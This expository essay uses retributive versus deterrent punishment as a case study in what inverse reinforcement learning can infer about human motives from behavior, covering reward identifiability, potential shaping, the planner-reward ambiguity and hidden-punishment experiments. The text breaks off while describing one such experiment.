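# Telling Terminal from Instrumental Motives in Human Punishment: What an AI Can and Cannot Learn from Behavior

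## One act of punishment, two possible motives

Punishment is deliberately making someone worse off in response to a wrong. Philosophers and psychologists have long separated two motives for it. Retribution is wanting the wrongdoer punished because they deserve it, whatever the consequences. Deterrence is using punishment to make future wrongs less likely. Textbooks pair retribution with Immanuel Kant and deterrence with Jeremy Bentham, and people still divide between the two motives when they argue about prison sentences.

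In daily life, a punishment usually serves both motives. A shopkeeper who bans a thief makes the thief worse off and also gives him a reason not to steal there again. Crockett, Özdemir and Fehr (2014), in *The Value of Vengeance and the Demand for Deterrence*, point out that this is true of any punishment the wrongdoer knows about, because it hurts him and he also learns that he has broken a norm and that somebody is willing to punish him for it. A bystander who sees only the ban cannot tell which of these effects the shopkeeper wanted.

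This difficulty matters in practice for AI systems that learn what people want by watching what they choose. A long record of punishments may fit retribution and deterrence equally well. But when punishment would prevent nothing, someone who wants retribution would still punish, while someone who wants only deterrence would not.

The distinction between terminal and instrumental motives applies to more than punishment. A terminal motive is wanting something for its own sake, and an instrumental motive is wanting it because it leads to something else you want. In *Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends*, Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy (2025) give the example of Alice, who has an AI assistant and picks vegetables over ice cream. If she likes vegetables better, her motive is terminal, and the assistant should cook them more often. If she dislikes the taste but eats them for her health, her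 motive is instrumental, and the assistant would do better to look for a healthier ice cream.

The same goes for a victim who punishes. If she does it to prevent the next offense, a lock would serve her just as well, provided it prevented the offense as surely and cost no more. If she wants the offender to suffer for what he did, the lock doesn't give her what she wants.

### A worked example

Suppose a victim can give up 1 unit to punish an offender. The units can stand for money or anything else she would trade for it. The sums below include only what she cares about, so they leave out the offender's loss.

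Model R, for retribution, describes a victim who gains 2 units from the punishment itself. She loses 1 by punishing, so she ends up 1 better off than if she hadn't punished.

In Model D, for exact deterrence, the victim cares about what the offender may do next but gains nothing from his suffering. She would lose 10 units from another offense. Punishing him lowers the chance of one by 0.2, say from 0.5 to 0.3, which is worth 0.2 × 10 = 2 units to her. Here too she loses 1 unit by punishing, so she again comes out 1 unit ahead.

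People do not reliably take the better of two options, so models of choice usually add some noise. A common way to do this is the logistic choice rule. Let d be the net gain from punishing compared with not punishing. The rule then gives the probability of punishing as

P(punish) = 1 / (1 + e^(−d)).

When d is 0 the victim is indifferent and punishes half the time. As d grows the probability climbs toward 1, and as d falls below 0 it sinks toward 0. With d = 1 it is 1 / (1 + 0.368), or about 73%. Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, describe the same idea under the name of noisy, or Boltzmann, rationality, in which the chance of an action is proportional to the exponential of its value. (Versions of the rule often include a multiplier on d that sets how sharply choices respond to value. Here it is 1.)

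Both victims therefore punish 73% of the time. Watching them longer does not help, because over a thousand such occasions R and D would each punish about 730 times. Marklund and colleagues use a version of the logistic rule that explains why. In their model of choice, the formula adds the reward a person collects along the way to the reward she expects to follow from where she ends up. R collects the 2 units now and D expects them later, but the choice depends only on the total.

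Now suppose the punishment is hidden, so the offender never learns of it. He might receive a smaller payment than he expected and put it down to bad luck. Since he doesn't know that anyone has punished him, he has no new reason to behave. If nobody else hears of the punishment either, it can't discourage other people from trying something similar.

D no longer gets the benefit of punishing but still bears the cost. Her net gain falls from +1 to −1, so the formula gives a 27% chance that she punishes. R wanted the offender to lose something, and he still does, so she still punishes 73% of the time. An observer who can see both open and hidden punishment can therefore tell R from D. Crockett and colleagues have run an experiment with real money on this principle.

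### A rule of thumb that looks like a wish

A victim who punishes in secret seems to want punishment for its own sake. But the victim could also be following a deterrence heuristic, a rule of thumb to punish because punishment usually deters. A person follows this rule even when punishment cannot deter.

Model H, for heuristic, describes a victim who follows such a rule. She wants exactly what D wants. The offender's suffering is worth nothing to her, and she would lose 10 from a further offense. But she decides differently. D works out what each punishment will prevent, while H credits every punishment with its usual value of 2. When punishment is open, her estimate is correct and she behaves just like D. When it is hidden, she still counts 2, subtracts the 1 she gives up to punish, and acts on a gain of 1 that does not exist.

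| Model | Open: true net gain | Open: chance of punishing | Hidden: net gain the victim acts on | Hidden: true net gain | Hidden: chance of punishing |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| R (retribution) | +1 | 73% | +1 | +1 | 73% |
| D (exact deterrence) | +1 | 73% | −1 | −1 | 27% |
| H (deterrence heuristic) | +1 | 73% | +1 | −1 | 73% |

R and H make the same choices in both settings. They differ only in the column of true net gains under hidden punishment, and no observer can infer those gains from their choices.

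In standard terminology, a reward function specifies numerically what an agent wants for its own sake. A planner turns a reward function into behavior, and it includes the agent's biases, habits and mistakes. A policy specifies what the agent does in each situation. H has D's reward function but a different planner, and R has D's planner but a different reward function, yet R and H have the same policy. A decomposition of an observed policy is a planner and a reward function that together produce it, so the policy R and H share has at least two decompositions.

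Inverse reinforcement learning looks for the reward function behind a given behavior, whereas ordinary reinforcement learning starts from a reward function and looks for behavior that earns a lot of reward. The inverse problem requires an assumption about the planner, and Armstrong and Mindermann note that researchers usually assume a person who chooses optimally, or optimally with some noise.

H punishes in secret 73% of the time. Punishing in secret prevents nothing, so a method that assumes her planner is exact apart from noise can explain this rate only by assigning 2 units of reward to the punishment itself. The method therefore returns model R, which is wrong. More data will make it more confident in that answer, because H's error is regular and, unlike noise, does not average out over many choices.

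A reward function is identifiable from a given kind of data if unlimited data of that kind would determine it uniquely. If the only candidates are R and D, open punishments alone do not identify the reward function, but open and hidden punishments together do. If H is also a candidate, R and H both remain possible even with both kinds of data. Armstrong and Mindermann prove a general theorem to the same effect, so this result does not depend on the convenient numbers in the example.

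### What a value learner stands to lose

An AI system that acts for people has to account for the difference between R's and H's motives. A system that only predicts people could ignore it, because R and H will do the same things and the same forecast fits both.

Suppose the victim has put such a system in charge of her affairs, and it can punish an offender who is leaving the country for good and will never learn that anyone punished him. Punishing him takes 1 from her. If she is R, it also brings her 2, so she gains 1 overall. If she is H, it brings her nothing, and she loses 1. Doing nothing leaves her at 0 in either case. The system should therefore punish him if she is R and refrain if she is H, even though its records are identical in both cases.

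Copying her would not solve the problem. A system that imitated her policy would punish in 73% of such cases. H would lose an average of 0.73 per case, exactly as she does when she acts for herself. R would gain an average of 0.73, but she would gain 1 if the system punished every time. Armstrong and Mindermann explain that learning a reward function is appealing partly because an agent that has one can outperform the human it learned from and can carry over to new environments. In this example, H's own performance falls far short of the best available, and only a system that has found the right decomposition can close that gap.

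A system that does whatever the victim asks still cannot tell from the request whether the victim is R or H, because both would ask for the same thing. Much of what people hope such systems will do also involves acting without a specific instruction, for example when drafting a company's rules for treating customers who cheat.

The two mistakes also have different consequences. A system that mistakes R for H will leave her without satisfactions she would have paid for. A system that mistakes H for R will count every cheap opportunity to punish as a gain of 1, including those no one would have noticed without the system, so it will have a reason to look for more. The system could not detect this mistake from either victim's record.

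### Whether anyone is like H

Psychologists have proposed something close to H, which might otherwise look like a model built only to match R. Jordan and Rand (2019), in *Signaling when no one is watching*, ask why people punish strangers in anonymous encounters that will never be repeated. Punishing a selfish person can earn the punisher a reputation for being trustworthy, but only if it is done in public. Jordan and Rand suggest that people often rely on a rule of thumb that reputation is usually at stake, without checking whether it is at stake now. Checking takes time and effort, and a person who is seen to calculate before doing the right thing may lose standing for it.

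In one of Jordan and Rand's examples, you miss an office collection for the homeless because of a meeting. Later, on the street, you see a stranger insult a homeless man, and nobody you know is there. Jordan and Rand predict that you will still be more inclined to tell the stranger off than if you had been at the collection, because you have had no other chance that day to show that you care.

They tested the idea in anonymous online experiments. The ones that measured costly punishment had 6,076 subjects in total. Subjects punished selfishness more when they had no opportunity to share a resource with a third party. In that condition, punishing would have revealed the most about their character if anyone had been watching. The pattern was stronger among people who deliberate less, who presumably rely more on rules of thumb. A fixed appetite for payback does not predict this pattern. The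 offender has done the same thing in both conditions and deserves the same for it, so R should punish him equally in both.

The result lends some support to the structure of model H, in which a calculation that is usually right keeps running where it no longer applies. It does not establish H itself, because the rule of thumb in H concerns the offender's future conduct, while the one Jordan and Rand describe concerns the punisher's reputation. In experiments with 8,440 people where expressing outrage cost nothing, their subjects also reported more outrage when they could not share. If outrage includes a wish to see the offender suffer, the reputational cue may have changed what the subjects wanted as well as how they pursued it. Some of the heuristic's effect would then belong in the reward function, and H and R would be harder to tell apart than they appear in the table.

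H also differs from a D who doubts that a hidden punishment will stay hidden. If D thinks there is an even chance that the offender will find out, punishing is worth half of 2 to her. That just covers the cost, so she punishes 50% of the time. She reaches H's 73% only if she is certain that the offender will find out. Jordan and Rand similarly distinguish people who check whether reputation is at stake and hedge against being wrong from people who do not check.

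### What anger evolved to do and what the angry person wants

Much punishment begins in anger, and a popular explanation is that anger evolved because it deters. But an emotion's evolved function need not be the aim of the person who feels it. The explanation therefore doesn't show that angry people punish in order to deter, and a value learner shouldn't side with H because of it.

In *Cognitive systems for revenge and forgiveness*, McCullough, Kurzban and Tabak argue that humans have an evolved system for revenge, which natural selection favored because retaliating discouraged aggressors and onlookers from harming the avenger in the future. In evolutionary biology, a mechanism's function is the effect that caused it to evolve, and nobody needs to have that effect in mind. McCullough and colleagues quote the philosopher Suzanne Uniacke, who calls revenge "personal and non-instrumental", meaning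 that the avenger wants the other person to suffer because that person made her suffer. They object that such definitions don't explain why revenge is enjoyable, which they attribute to its deterrent effect.

McCullough and colleagues discuss a driver who behaves aggressively toward another driver who has wronged him on the road and whom he will never meet again. His aggression deters nobody, but they still count it as revenge because the system that produced it evolved for deterrence, possibly in a world where people met the same few others repeatedly. They use "deterrence" for an evolved function, whereas Crockett and colleagues use it for a motive, something the punisher is trying to bring about. The driver's anger may therefore have a deterrent function even if he has no motive to deter anyone.

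Alice's ice cream is a milder example of the same point. People probably like sweet things because sugar supplied their ancestors with calories, but it does not follow that Alice eats ice cream for the calories. An assistant that served her lard for its calories would have misunderstood her. Armstrong and Mindermann raise this issue when they discuss proposals to treat human biases as sensible behavior in an ancestral environment. They object, among other things, that this would require human goals to be roughly the same as evolution's goals, which they flatly deny.

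*Flexible theft and resolute punishment* (MacGlashan, Littman and Cushman, 2014) makes the separation explicit in a computer simulation. Its agents could steal from one another and punish theft, and they learned from experience by a standard reinforcement learning algorithm. Objective rewards determined how many offspring each agent left. What an agent learned and did was guided by a separate, subjective reward function, which evolved over the generations. The agents typically evolved a bias toward punishing thieves that was too strong for experience to undo. They also evolved a weak bias against stealing, which they could quickly unlearn when they met a victim who did not punish. The paper also reports an experiment in which human participants showed a similar pattern of flexible theft and stubborn punishment.

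In this simulation, the effects of punishment led to more offspring, and the agents evolved to find punishing rewarding in itself. They are cases of model R with a deterrent history. The simulation shows that this can happen, but it cannot show that humans evolved the same way. It let only the subjective reward function evolve, so a bias toward punishment could not have appeared anywhere else. The stubborn human punishers do not settle the question either, since both R and H keep punishing when it has stopped working. *Evolution of Flexibility and Rigidity in Retaliatory Punishment*, a later study by an overlapping group (Morris, MacGlashan and colleagues, 2017), finds that whether punishment evolves to be rigid or flexible depends on how the two parties learn from each other. Flexibility lets a player adapt to different opponents, but in a competitive game it can also lead the player into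 systematically worse behavior.

The premise that punishment evolved to deter is in dispute. In *Punishment*, Raihani and Bshary (2019) review the experimental evidence and find that punishment often provokes retaliation instead of the cooperation it was supposed to produce. They propose that it also has a competitive function. A punisher who gives up 1 unit of payoff to reduce a rival's by 2 improves her position relative to his, whether or not he behaves better afterwards. If they are right, selection shaped human anger partly around rank and relative payoff, and none of the three models describes that part.

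Even if the deterrent account is fully correct, it is compatible with both R and H. Selection acts on motives only through the behavior they produce. An ancestor who wanted payback for its own sake and an ancestor who believed every punishment would have its usual deterrent effect would have retaliated on the same occasions, frightened off the same aggressors, and left, on average, the same number of children.

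## What further observation and simplicity can and cannot settle

If a value learner cannot infer a victim's motive from her past punishments, it can observe her in more situations or choose the simplest explanation of everything she does. Whether either helps depends on what makes her motive ambiguous.

Ng and Russell's 2000 paper introducing inverse reinforcement learning already acknowledged that several reward functions can fit the same behavior, as Skalse and Abate (2024) recount in *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*. Armstrong and Mindermann summarize two kinds of this problem that Amin and Singh distinguished in 2016: representational unidentifiability, where different numbers express the same wants, and experimental unidentifiability, where the person is observed in too few environments. Armstrong and Mindermann add a third, which arises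 when nobody knows how the person errs.

### Changing the units

If we multiply all the rewards of D, the victim who punishes only to prevent further offenses, by 3, punishing has a reward of −3 and another offense has a reward of −30. If she always takes the better option, she makes the same choices as before. Adding the same constant to every reward doesn't change her choices either, as long as they don't affect how long the situation lasts. This ambiguity is called representational unidentifiability, and it is harmless because the order of her preferences stays the same.

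Under the logistic choice rule, the size of the rewards does affect behavior. Tripling D's net gain from 1 to 3 raises her chance of punishing in the open from 73% to 95%. But a victim with the original rewards who chose less randomly could also punish 95% of the time, so the learner cannot tell stronger wants from less random choices. Skalse and Abate prove that a learner that is wrong about how noisy a person's choices are will still rank her possible policies correctly. They also prove that a learner that assumes Boltzmann rationality must make no other mistake about the planner to get the whole ranking right.

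The scale would matter to a system that had to weigh her wish for punishment against the offender's wish to be left alone, but not to one that only had to decide whether she wants retribution or deterrence, since changing the units cannot turn one motive into the other.

### Moving reward from the end to the means

Potential shaping, which Ng and colleagues introduced in 1999, does turn one into the other. It replaces a reward function R with

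R′(s,a) = R(s,a) + γE[Φ(s′)] − Φ(s).

Here s is the state the person is in, a is what she does, and s′ is the state that follows. E is the average over the states that might follow, weighted by their probabilities. The discount factor γ, between 0 and 1, sets how much less a reward counts if it comes one step later. The potential Φ is any assignment of numbers to states.

Shaping doesn't change her choices because the additions cancel. Each step adds the potential of the state she enters and subtracts the potential of the state she leaves, so the potential of every state along the way is added once and subtracted once. If the final state has a potential of 0, only the potential of the starting state remains. She can't change where she started, so the value of every plan shifts by the same amount.

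We can apply this to D when punishment is open. We set γ to 1, as though the next encounter were soon, and define the potential of each state as her expected payoff from it if she doesn't punish. The potential is −5 right after the first offense, since she has an even chance of losing 10. It is −10 if a second offense happens and 0 if none does.

| What happens | D's reward | Calculation | Shaped reward |
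|---|---|---|---|
| She punishes | −1 | −1 + 0.3 × (−10) + 5 | +1 |
| She refrains | 0 | 0 + 0.5 × (−10) + 5 | 0 |
| Another offense occurs | −10 | −10 + 0 + 10 | 0 |
| No further offense occurs | 0 | 0 + 0 − 0 | 0 |

The shaped reward function is that of model R, in which the victim wants retribution. Punishing gives her a net reward of 1, and further offenses don't reduce it. Shaping has moved the reward from the later goal of avoiding an offense to the earlier means, punishment.

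The +1 in the table was calculated using 0.3, the chance that an offender who knows about the punishment will offend again. If the punishment is hidden, that chance rises to 0.5, so D does better to refrain. The shaped reward still gives +1 for punishing, because the learner inferred it in a world where punishment deterred. The learner will therefore predict that D punishes 73% of the time, when she will do so 27% of the time. Repeating the calculation with 0.5 would give the right answer, −1, but a learner that has only the shaped reward cannot tell that a probability was used to calculate it.

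The same holds for punishments that come in degrees, such as a fine of any size. In *Fast Rates for Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour (2026) extend earlier results from finite to continuous states and actions. They show that, in a fixed environment, a noisily optimal person's behavior determines her reward function only up to potential shaping and changes in cases that never arise. The shaping term in their theorem contains the environment's transition probabilities.

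### How large this ambiguity is

Skalse and Abate let the reward depend on what happens next as well as on the state and the action, which helps locate the problem more precisely. D's shaped reward for punishing is then −6 if another offense follows and +4 if none does, instead of a flat +1. These average to +1 when the chance of an offense is 0.3 and to −1 when it is 0.5, while refraining averages 0 in both settings. A learner that kept a separate reward for each outcome would therefore be right about hidden punishment too, even though it had shaped the reward.

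Skalse and Abate use the term S′-redistribution for changing the rewards for an action's different outcomes while keeping their average the same. Choices depend only on that average, so the learner cannot determine from any amount of open punishment whether the victim's reward is −6 or +4 depending on the outcome, or +1 regardless of the outcome. Skalse and Abate prove that two reward functions give a Boltzmann-rational person the same policy exactly when some combination of potential shaping and S′-redistribution turns one into the other.

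A person who never errs reveals even less. If a victim always punishes in the open, the learner finds out that she prefers punishing to refraining, but not by how much. If she chose noisily, the learner could infer the strength of her preference from how often she punished. Skalse and Abate show that, outside an environment with a single state and two actions, optimal behavior does not in general reveal how a person ranks the policies she doesn't follow.

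None of this matters for a Boltzmann-rational person as long as her environment stays the same, because every reward function that fits her behavior then ranks her policies in the same order. This may be part of why inverse reinforcement learning can work well in practice. In their survey *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Rawat and Rust (2026) describe what they believe is its largest published application. Researchers used 110 million Google Maps trips to learn how travelers trade off time, distance, hills and scenery, and the resulting recommendations improved route quality by 16–24%. The roads where travelers received recommendations presumably worked much like the roads in the trip data.

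The guarantee disappears in an environment with different probabilities, even if the difference is tiny. Suppose D gained an extra 700 units whenever she punished and another offense followed, and lost an extra 300 whenever she punished and none did. With a 0.3 chance of an offense, the extra gains and losses both average 210, so she behaves as before. At a chance of 0.31, they average 217 and 207, so she has 10 more units of reason to punish. Larger gains and losses in the same ratio would make this change arbitrarily large. Skalse and Abate measure the distance between reward functions on a scale from 0 to 1, and prove that any policy observed in the old environment fits pairs of reward functions whose distance in the new one is 1 or arbitrarily close to it.

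That is a worst case over every mathematically possible reward function, and nobody would attribute the values 700 and 300 to a real victim. A learner with a mild preference for small rewards would reject them too. But the same preference would mislead it when it chooses between R and D. R's satisfaction of 2 explains the open punishments as well as D's loss of 10 does, so the learner will lean toward retribution whatever the victim wants.

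### What a second environment adds

When an experiment can't separate the two motives, the remedy is to observe the person in another setting. Here a is what punishing is worth to a victim in itself, minus its cost, and L is what she would lose from another offense. Punishing in the open lowers the chance of another offense by 0.2, so her net gain is a + 0.2L. Punishing in secret doesn't change that chance, so her net gain is a. Inverting the logistic rule converts the observed frequency of punishment in each setting into a net gain, which gives the learner two equations in two unknowns. For three victims who all punish 73% of the time in the open, the solutions are as follows.

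| Chance of punishing in secret | a | L | Motive |
|---|---|---|---|
| 73% | +1 | 0 | Retribution |
| 50% | 0 | 5 | Both |
| 27% | −1 | 10 | Deterrence |

The victim in the middle row gets 1 unit of satisfaction from the punishment itself, which just offsets what she gives up to punish. She punishes more in the open because she also fears another offense.

The two environments have to differ in how much punishment deters. If offenses were more common in the second one, and punishment lowered their chance from 0.6 to 0.4, the learner would only get its first equation again. *Inferring Transferable Rewards via Active Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Villin, Freihaut and colleagues, 2026) reports that as few as two sufficiently different environments are enough to remove the ambiguity. The paper studies which environments to use when observations are hard to obtain. Its algorithm first observes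 the person in each available environment. Once it has a usable estimate of her reward function, it chooses the environment where another observation would most reduce uncertainty about the parts of that function that affect her behavior elsewhere. In the paper's experiments, it needed up to five times fewer demonstrations than the comparison methods. By this logic, a learner with plenty of ordinary punishments on record would look for cases where punishment deters much more or much less than usual.

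An AI could not make up for the lack of such cases by observing more ordinary ones. *Multi-Modal, Multi-Environment Machine Teaching for Robust Reward Learning* (2026) proves that even unlimited feedback from one environment may not determine the reward function a system needs in another.

These methods assume that what the person wants stays the same when the environment changes. A victim who wants the offender to know why he is suffering breaks that assumption, because hiding the punishment takes away part of what she wanted. She would punish less when the punishment is secret, so the two equations would make her look more like D than she is.

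A learner also needs to know how the person weighs the future, since punishing to deter burdens the victim now and benefits her later. In most models, a reward t steps away counts γ^t times as much as one now. Experiments suggest that people are closer to hyperbolic discounting, in which it counts 1/(1 + kt) times as much, and a larger k means steeper discounting. In *Partial Identifiability in Inverse Reinforcement Learning For Agents With Non-Exponential Discounting*, Skalse and Abate (2025) give the example of someone who can buy a gym membership (−1), exercise at the next step (−16), and enjoy a benefit at the step after that (+30). With k = 1, the whole plan is worth −1 − 8 + 10 = 1 at the outset, so she buys the membership. Once she has it, exercising is worth −16 + 15 = −1, so she doesn't exercise. Her preferences therefore don't determine a single best plan. Skalse and Abate prove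 that the behavior of such people is not, in general, enough to identify the right policy for them. A victim who resolves to press charges and then drops the matter may be in the same position, whichever motive she started with.

Economists who estimate preferences from behavior face the same identification problem. Rawat and Rust explain that these economists, like machine learning researchers, assume people act to maximize an expected reward, which lets them predict behavior in conditions nobody has yet observed. In one example, economists inferred what Danish car buyers want from their behavior under a very high purchase tax that had hardly varied, then predicted how buyers would respond to lower rates. Predicting what a victim would do if punishment stopped deterring is the same kind of task, and it goes wrong if she doesn't maximize what the learner thinks she maximizes.

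### When nobody knows how the person errs

H, who punishes by a rule of thumb, is such a victim. She punishes as often in secret as in the open, so the two equations give a = 1 and L = 0, which describes R. Observing her in a third or fourth environment would give the same answer, because her rule doesn't depend on how well punishment works there.

Allowing for mistakes helps only if they are of the right kind. Villin and colleagues extend their guarantees to people who fall short of the best policy, with an added error proportional to the shortfall. Skalse and Abate show that a learner that needs only the best policy, not the full ranking, can use the Boltzmann model for anyone who takes every action at least occasionally and the best one most often. H doesn't meet that condition, because her most frequent choice in secret is the wrong one.

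Armstrong and Mindermann prove that the difficulty is completely general. They suppose that the learner already knows a person's whole policy, so further observation would add nothing. The first part of their theorem is that for any policy and any reward function, some planner turns that reward function into that policy. To prove this, it is enough to define a planner that outputs that policy no matter what reward function it receives. The second part is that for any planner and any policy it can produce, some reward function makes it produce that policy, which is true by the definition of "can produce."

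A lifetime of punishing is therefore compatible with a horror of punishment, and with an exclusive interest in stamps. A learner that works with probabilities is no better off. To find out how well a reward function R explains a policy π, it has to compute

P(π | R) = Σ P(π | R, p) P(p),

where the sum runs over all planners p. P(p) is how likely each planner was before the learner saw anything, and observing the policy cannot supply it. Armstrong and Mindermann compare this with David Hume's argument that no conclusion about what ought to be follows from premises that concern only what is.

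Nor can the system protect itself by acting cautiously. The regret of a policy is the difference between what it achieves and what the best policy would have achieved, measured by the true reward function. Armstrong and Mindermann take over a bound that Everitt and colleagues proved in 2017 for agents that see only a corrupted version of their reward. For any policy π that the system might follow,

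max Reg(π, R) ≥ ½ max Reg(π′, R),

where the maximum on the left is over all reward functions R, and the one on the right is over all reward functions and all policies π′. Whatever the system does, some reward function makes its regret at least half as large as the worst regret possible.

A single choice shows where the half comes from. Suppose the system can punish or refrain, and each option could be worth anything from −1 to 1 to the victim. The largest possible regret is 2, from taking an option worth −1 when the other was worth 1. A system that always punishes risks that regret, and so does one that always refrains. A system that tosses a coin would get 0 on average in that case, when it could have had 1, so its worst expected regret is 1. No other policy has a lower worst case. The system could do much better on average if it had good grounds for thinking some reward functions more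 likely than others, but those grounds would have to come from something other than the victim's behavior.

### Why the simplest explanation is no better

When many hypotheses fit the data, scientists usually prefer the simple ones, which gets around many results of this type. Armstrong and Mindermann's main result is that simplicity fails here, because some of the simplest decompositions of any policy are useless. Simplicity does seem to rule out a planner that turns a love of stamps into a lifetime of punishing, since that planner would have to be absurdly contrived. But it doesn't rule out three useless decompositions that they describe and call degenerate.

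In one of them, the pair (p_π, 0), the person wants nothing because her reward function is zero everywhere. Her planner outputs the policy π whatever the reward function is, so she punishes by rule, as a thermostat switches on the heating. She would be no worse off if she never punished again, or if the offender came back every day. A system that accepted this explanation would have no reason to do anything for her.

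The pair (p_g, R_π) treats everything the victim does as an end, as Model R treats punishment. The reward function gives 1 for whatever the policy prescribes in each situation and 0 for anything else. The greedy planner takes the action with the highest immediate reward and ignores the future. Under this explanation, she punishes because she wants to punish at that moment, and she locks her door because she enjoys turning the key. She never makes a mistake, so a system that served her would copy her exactly, including her secret punishments.

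The pair (−p_g, −R_π) negates both the planner and the reward. The victim gets −1 for everything she does and 0 for the alternatives, and her planner picks the action with the lowest immediate reward. Under this pair, she hates punishing and makes a mistake every time she does it. A system that believed this would stop her from punishing, but also from locking her door.

Armstrong and Mindermann measure simplicity by Kolmogorov complexity, the length of the shortest computer program that outputs a description of the thing in question. Write K for this length. Anyone who has a decomposition (p, R) that fits the policy can recover the policy with one short instruction, which is to apply the planner to the reward function. So K(π) is at most K(p, R) plus a small constant. In the other direction, anyone who has the policy can build each degenerate pair from it with a few lines of code. The first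 pair, for example, needs only "ignore the reward and output π." Putting the two steps together gives

K(degenerate pair) ≤ K(p, R) + a small constant

for every pair (p, R) that fits. However sensible an explanation of the victim's behavior is, it can't be more than a few lines shorter than the degenerate ones.

Reversing the sign of an entire explanation adds just as little complexity. If −p is the planner that does with any reward function what p would do with its negative, then −p given −R produces the same policy as p given R, because the two minus signs cancel. The negative of the true decomposition of H describes a woman who welcomes offenses and is glad to lose money, but who errs so consistently that she behaves like someone who wants to deter. This description is only two minus signs longer than the true one, but a system that acted on it would help the offenders.

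Simplicity is also a poor guide to the narrower choice between R and H. If the record contains only punishments, R is probably the shorter explanation, since it doesn't have to assume a loss from future offenses or a mistaken estimate. A learner that preferred short explanations would then conclude that the victim wants retribution because R is shorter, whatever she actually wants. A wider record might favor H, because the dislike of offenses that H assumes would also explain her locks and insurance. But a victim can dislike offenses and also want revenge, so the locks and insurance don't show what she wants from a punishment.

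### Where the result could give way

The length of a program depends on the language it is written in. The result would be false in a language that had a one-character name for the sensible explanation of a person's behavior and needed thousands of characters for every other explanation. Armstrong and Mindermann therefore restrict the result to "reasonable" languages, where the few operations that build the degenerate pairs have short programs. They acknowledge that defining a reasonable language is a long-standing open problem. Still, the restriction seems mild, because taking the highest of several numbers and changing a sign are short programs in any ordinary language. A language designed to describe human motives briefly would also have its designer's view of those motives built into it.

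Even a small constant can strongly affect what a learner concludes. Under the usual simplicity prior, each additional bit of length halves an explanation's probability, so a difference of only ten bits changes the relative probability by a factor of about a thousand. A sensible explanation could be ten bits shorter than its negative, and a learner would then strongly favor it. But this advantage would come from the choice of programming language, and in another reasonable language the negative might be shorter.

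Armstrong and Mindermann also conjecture that the sensible decomposition is much more complex than the degenerate ones, and they give qualitative arguments for this. One is that a full account of a person's biases contains a great deal of numerical detail. In a well-known experiment, thinking about the last digits of their social security numbers changed how much people were willing to pay for goods. A full account has to specify how strong this bias is, and why it seems to be stronger for chocolate than for wine. An account of H would likewise have to specify which wrongs trigger her rule of thumb, and what would make her stop and calculate. Their other arguments are that people from different cultures explain the same behavior differently, and that centuries of thinking about rationality have produced no simple procedure for inferring motives from behavior.

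Simplicity doesn't identify the motive whether or not this conjecture is true. If it is true, a learner that follows simplicity will rank a degenerate explanation above the sensible one. If not, the sensible explanation is about as short as the degenerate ones, so the learner can't use simplicity to choose between them.

Other measures of simplicity don't obviously do better. One could count a program's running time as well as its length, but the planner that ignores its reward function runs as fast as the policy itself. Limiting the complexity of only the planner or only the reward function doesn't help, because each degenerate pair has one part that is as simple as possible. Some people have suggested to Armstrong and Mindermann that the two parts should have about the same complexity. This would exclude all three pairs, but not mixtures of them, such as one in which a victim punishes men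 because she wants to and women because she follows a rule that serves none of her wishes.

Armstrong and Mindermann raise the most natural objection themselves, which is that people read each other's motives every day and often agree. Their theorem applies to human observers as much as to machines, so they conclude that people must share priors that go beyond simplicity and were not learned by observation, which they call normative assumptions. The reply is convincing but limited, because it treats human agreement as both the evidence for a right answer and the standard for one. They call a decomposition "reasonable" if it fits human judgments about rationality. That standard may be too loose to use for punishment. Two observers who would agree at once that a man running for a bus wants to catch it can still disagree about whether a judge who imposes a long sentence is avenging the victim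 or protecting the public.

Asking the punisher doesn't remove the need for such assumptions, because the learner has to decide how far to trust her answer. As Armstrong and Mindermann point out, people's reports of their own values can change with the order of the questions, and people tend to overlook their own biases. When Slovic and Tversky gave people arguments about which choice was rational in a decision problem, some changed their minds. A victim who punishes in secret may likewise say that she was wrong to do it or that the offender deserved it, depending on who asks and when.

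### Looking inside the head

The theorem concerns only behavior, so it doesn't cover evidence about what happens in a punisher's brain. Armstrong and Mindermann illustrate the use of such evidence with a poker game. Alice holds a very strong hand, but Bob has been betting as though his were stronger. She calls his bet. She may want to win money and have judged from the cards that she probably will. Or she may want to flatter Bob by losing to him, and have judged from his confidence that he holds the better hand. These opposite motives lead to the same action. But if Alice were a computer program, one could look at her code. If she wanted to win, the code would estimate her chance of winning from the cards and call if it was above one half. If she wanted to lose, it would estimate that chance from Bob's manner and call if it was below one half.

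Reading the code works only if the variables mean what their names suggest, so that a quantity labeled "chance of winning" really is the chance of winning. Armstrong and Mindermann point out that this is the old problem of symbol grounding, the question of what connects a symbol inside a system to the thing it stands for. The programmers of the theft simulation by MacGlashan, Littman and Cushman had labeled one part of each agent its reward function, but the parts of a brain have no such labels. A neuroscientist who finds a signal that rises when people punish has to make an assumption about what counts as wanting to decide whether to call that signal reward.

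With such an assumption, brain data could rule out certain motives. Suppose researchers agree that exact deterrence requires an estimate of what the offender will do next. If a victim's brain forms no such estimate when she punishes, D doesn't describe her, though her secret punishments had already shown that. R and H are harder to separate because both attach a fixed value of 2 to punishing. In R that value is a satisfaction, and in H it is a stored belief about what punishment usually achieves. To tell them apart, a researcher would need to know which of these the value represents, perhaps by finding out how it formed or whether it would fade if the victim learned that punishment had stopped working.

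## Designing choices in which punishment cannot deter

In everyday life, punishment nearly always has some chance of deterring somebody. An experimenter can remove that chance by controlling who learns of a punishment and when. If people still punish, exact deterrence (model D) can't be their only motive. But interpreting any such experiment requires an assumption about what the punishers believed or cared about, and under a different assumption the same results can be evidence for a different motive.

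### Punishment the offender never hears about

Crockett and colleagues used a game for three anonymous players. A punisher and a bystander receive 5 Swiss francs each, which they can entrust to a trustee. Entrusted money is multiplied by between 2 and 6. The trustee then decides whether to send 0%, 25% or 50% of it back to one of the two players, while a computer decides what the other one gets. Finally, the punisher receives another 5 francs, which he can keep or spend on reducing the trustee's payoff by 2 francs for every franc spent.

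In an open game, the trustee receives a message about whether the punisher punished him. In a hidden game, he receives only his money. He doesn't know how much the entrusted money grew or what the computer sent back, so a small payment could be bad luck rather than punishment. The 111 punishers, all men, had to pass a quiz on these rules before playing. Each played 54 games with different people and received his payoff from one game drawn at random.

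Hidden punishment alone would not be evidence of retribution, because a punisher might dislike others having more than he does, or might enjoy making anybody poorer. Crockett and colleagues therefore added games in which the computer made all the trustee's decisions, so that he had done nothing to deserve punishment. These motives differ in whether they would lead punishers to spend more after an unfair return than after a fair one.

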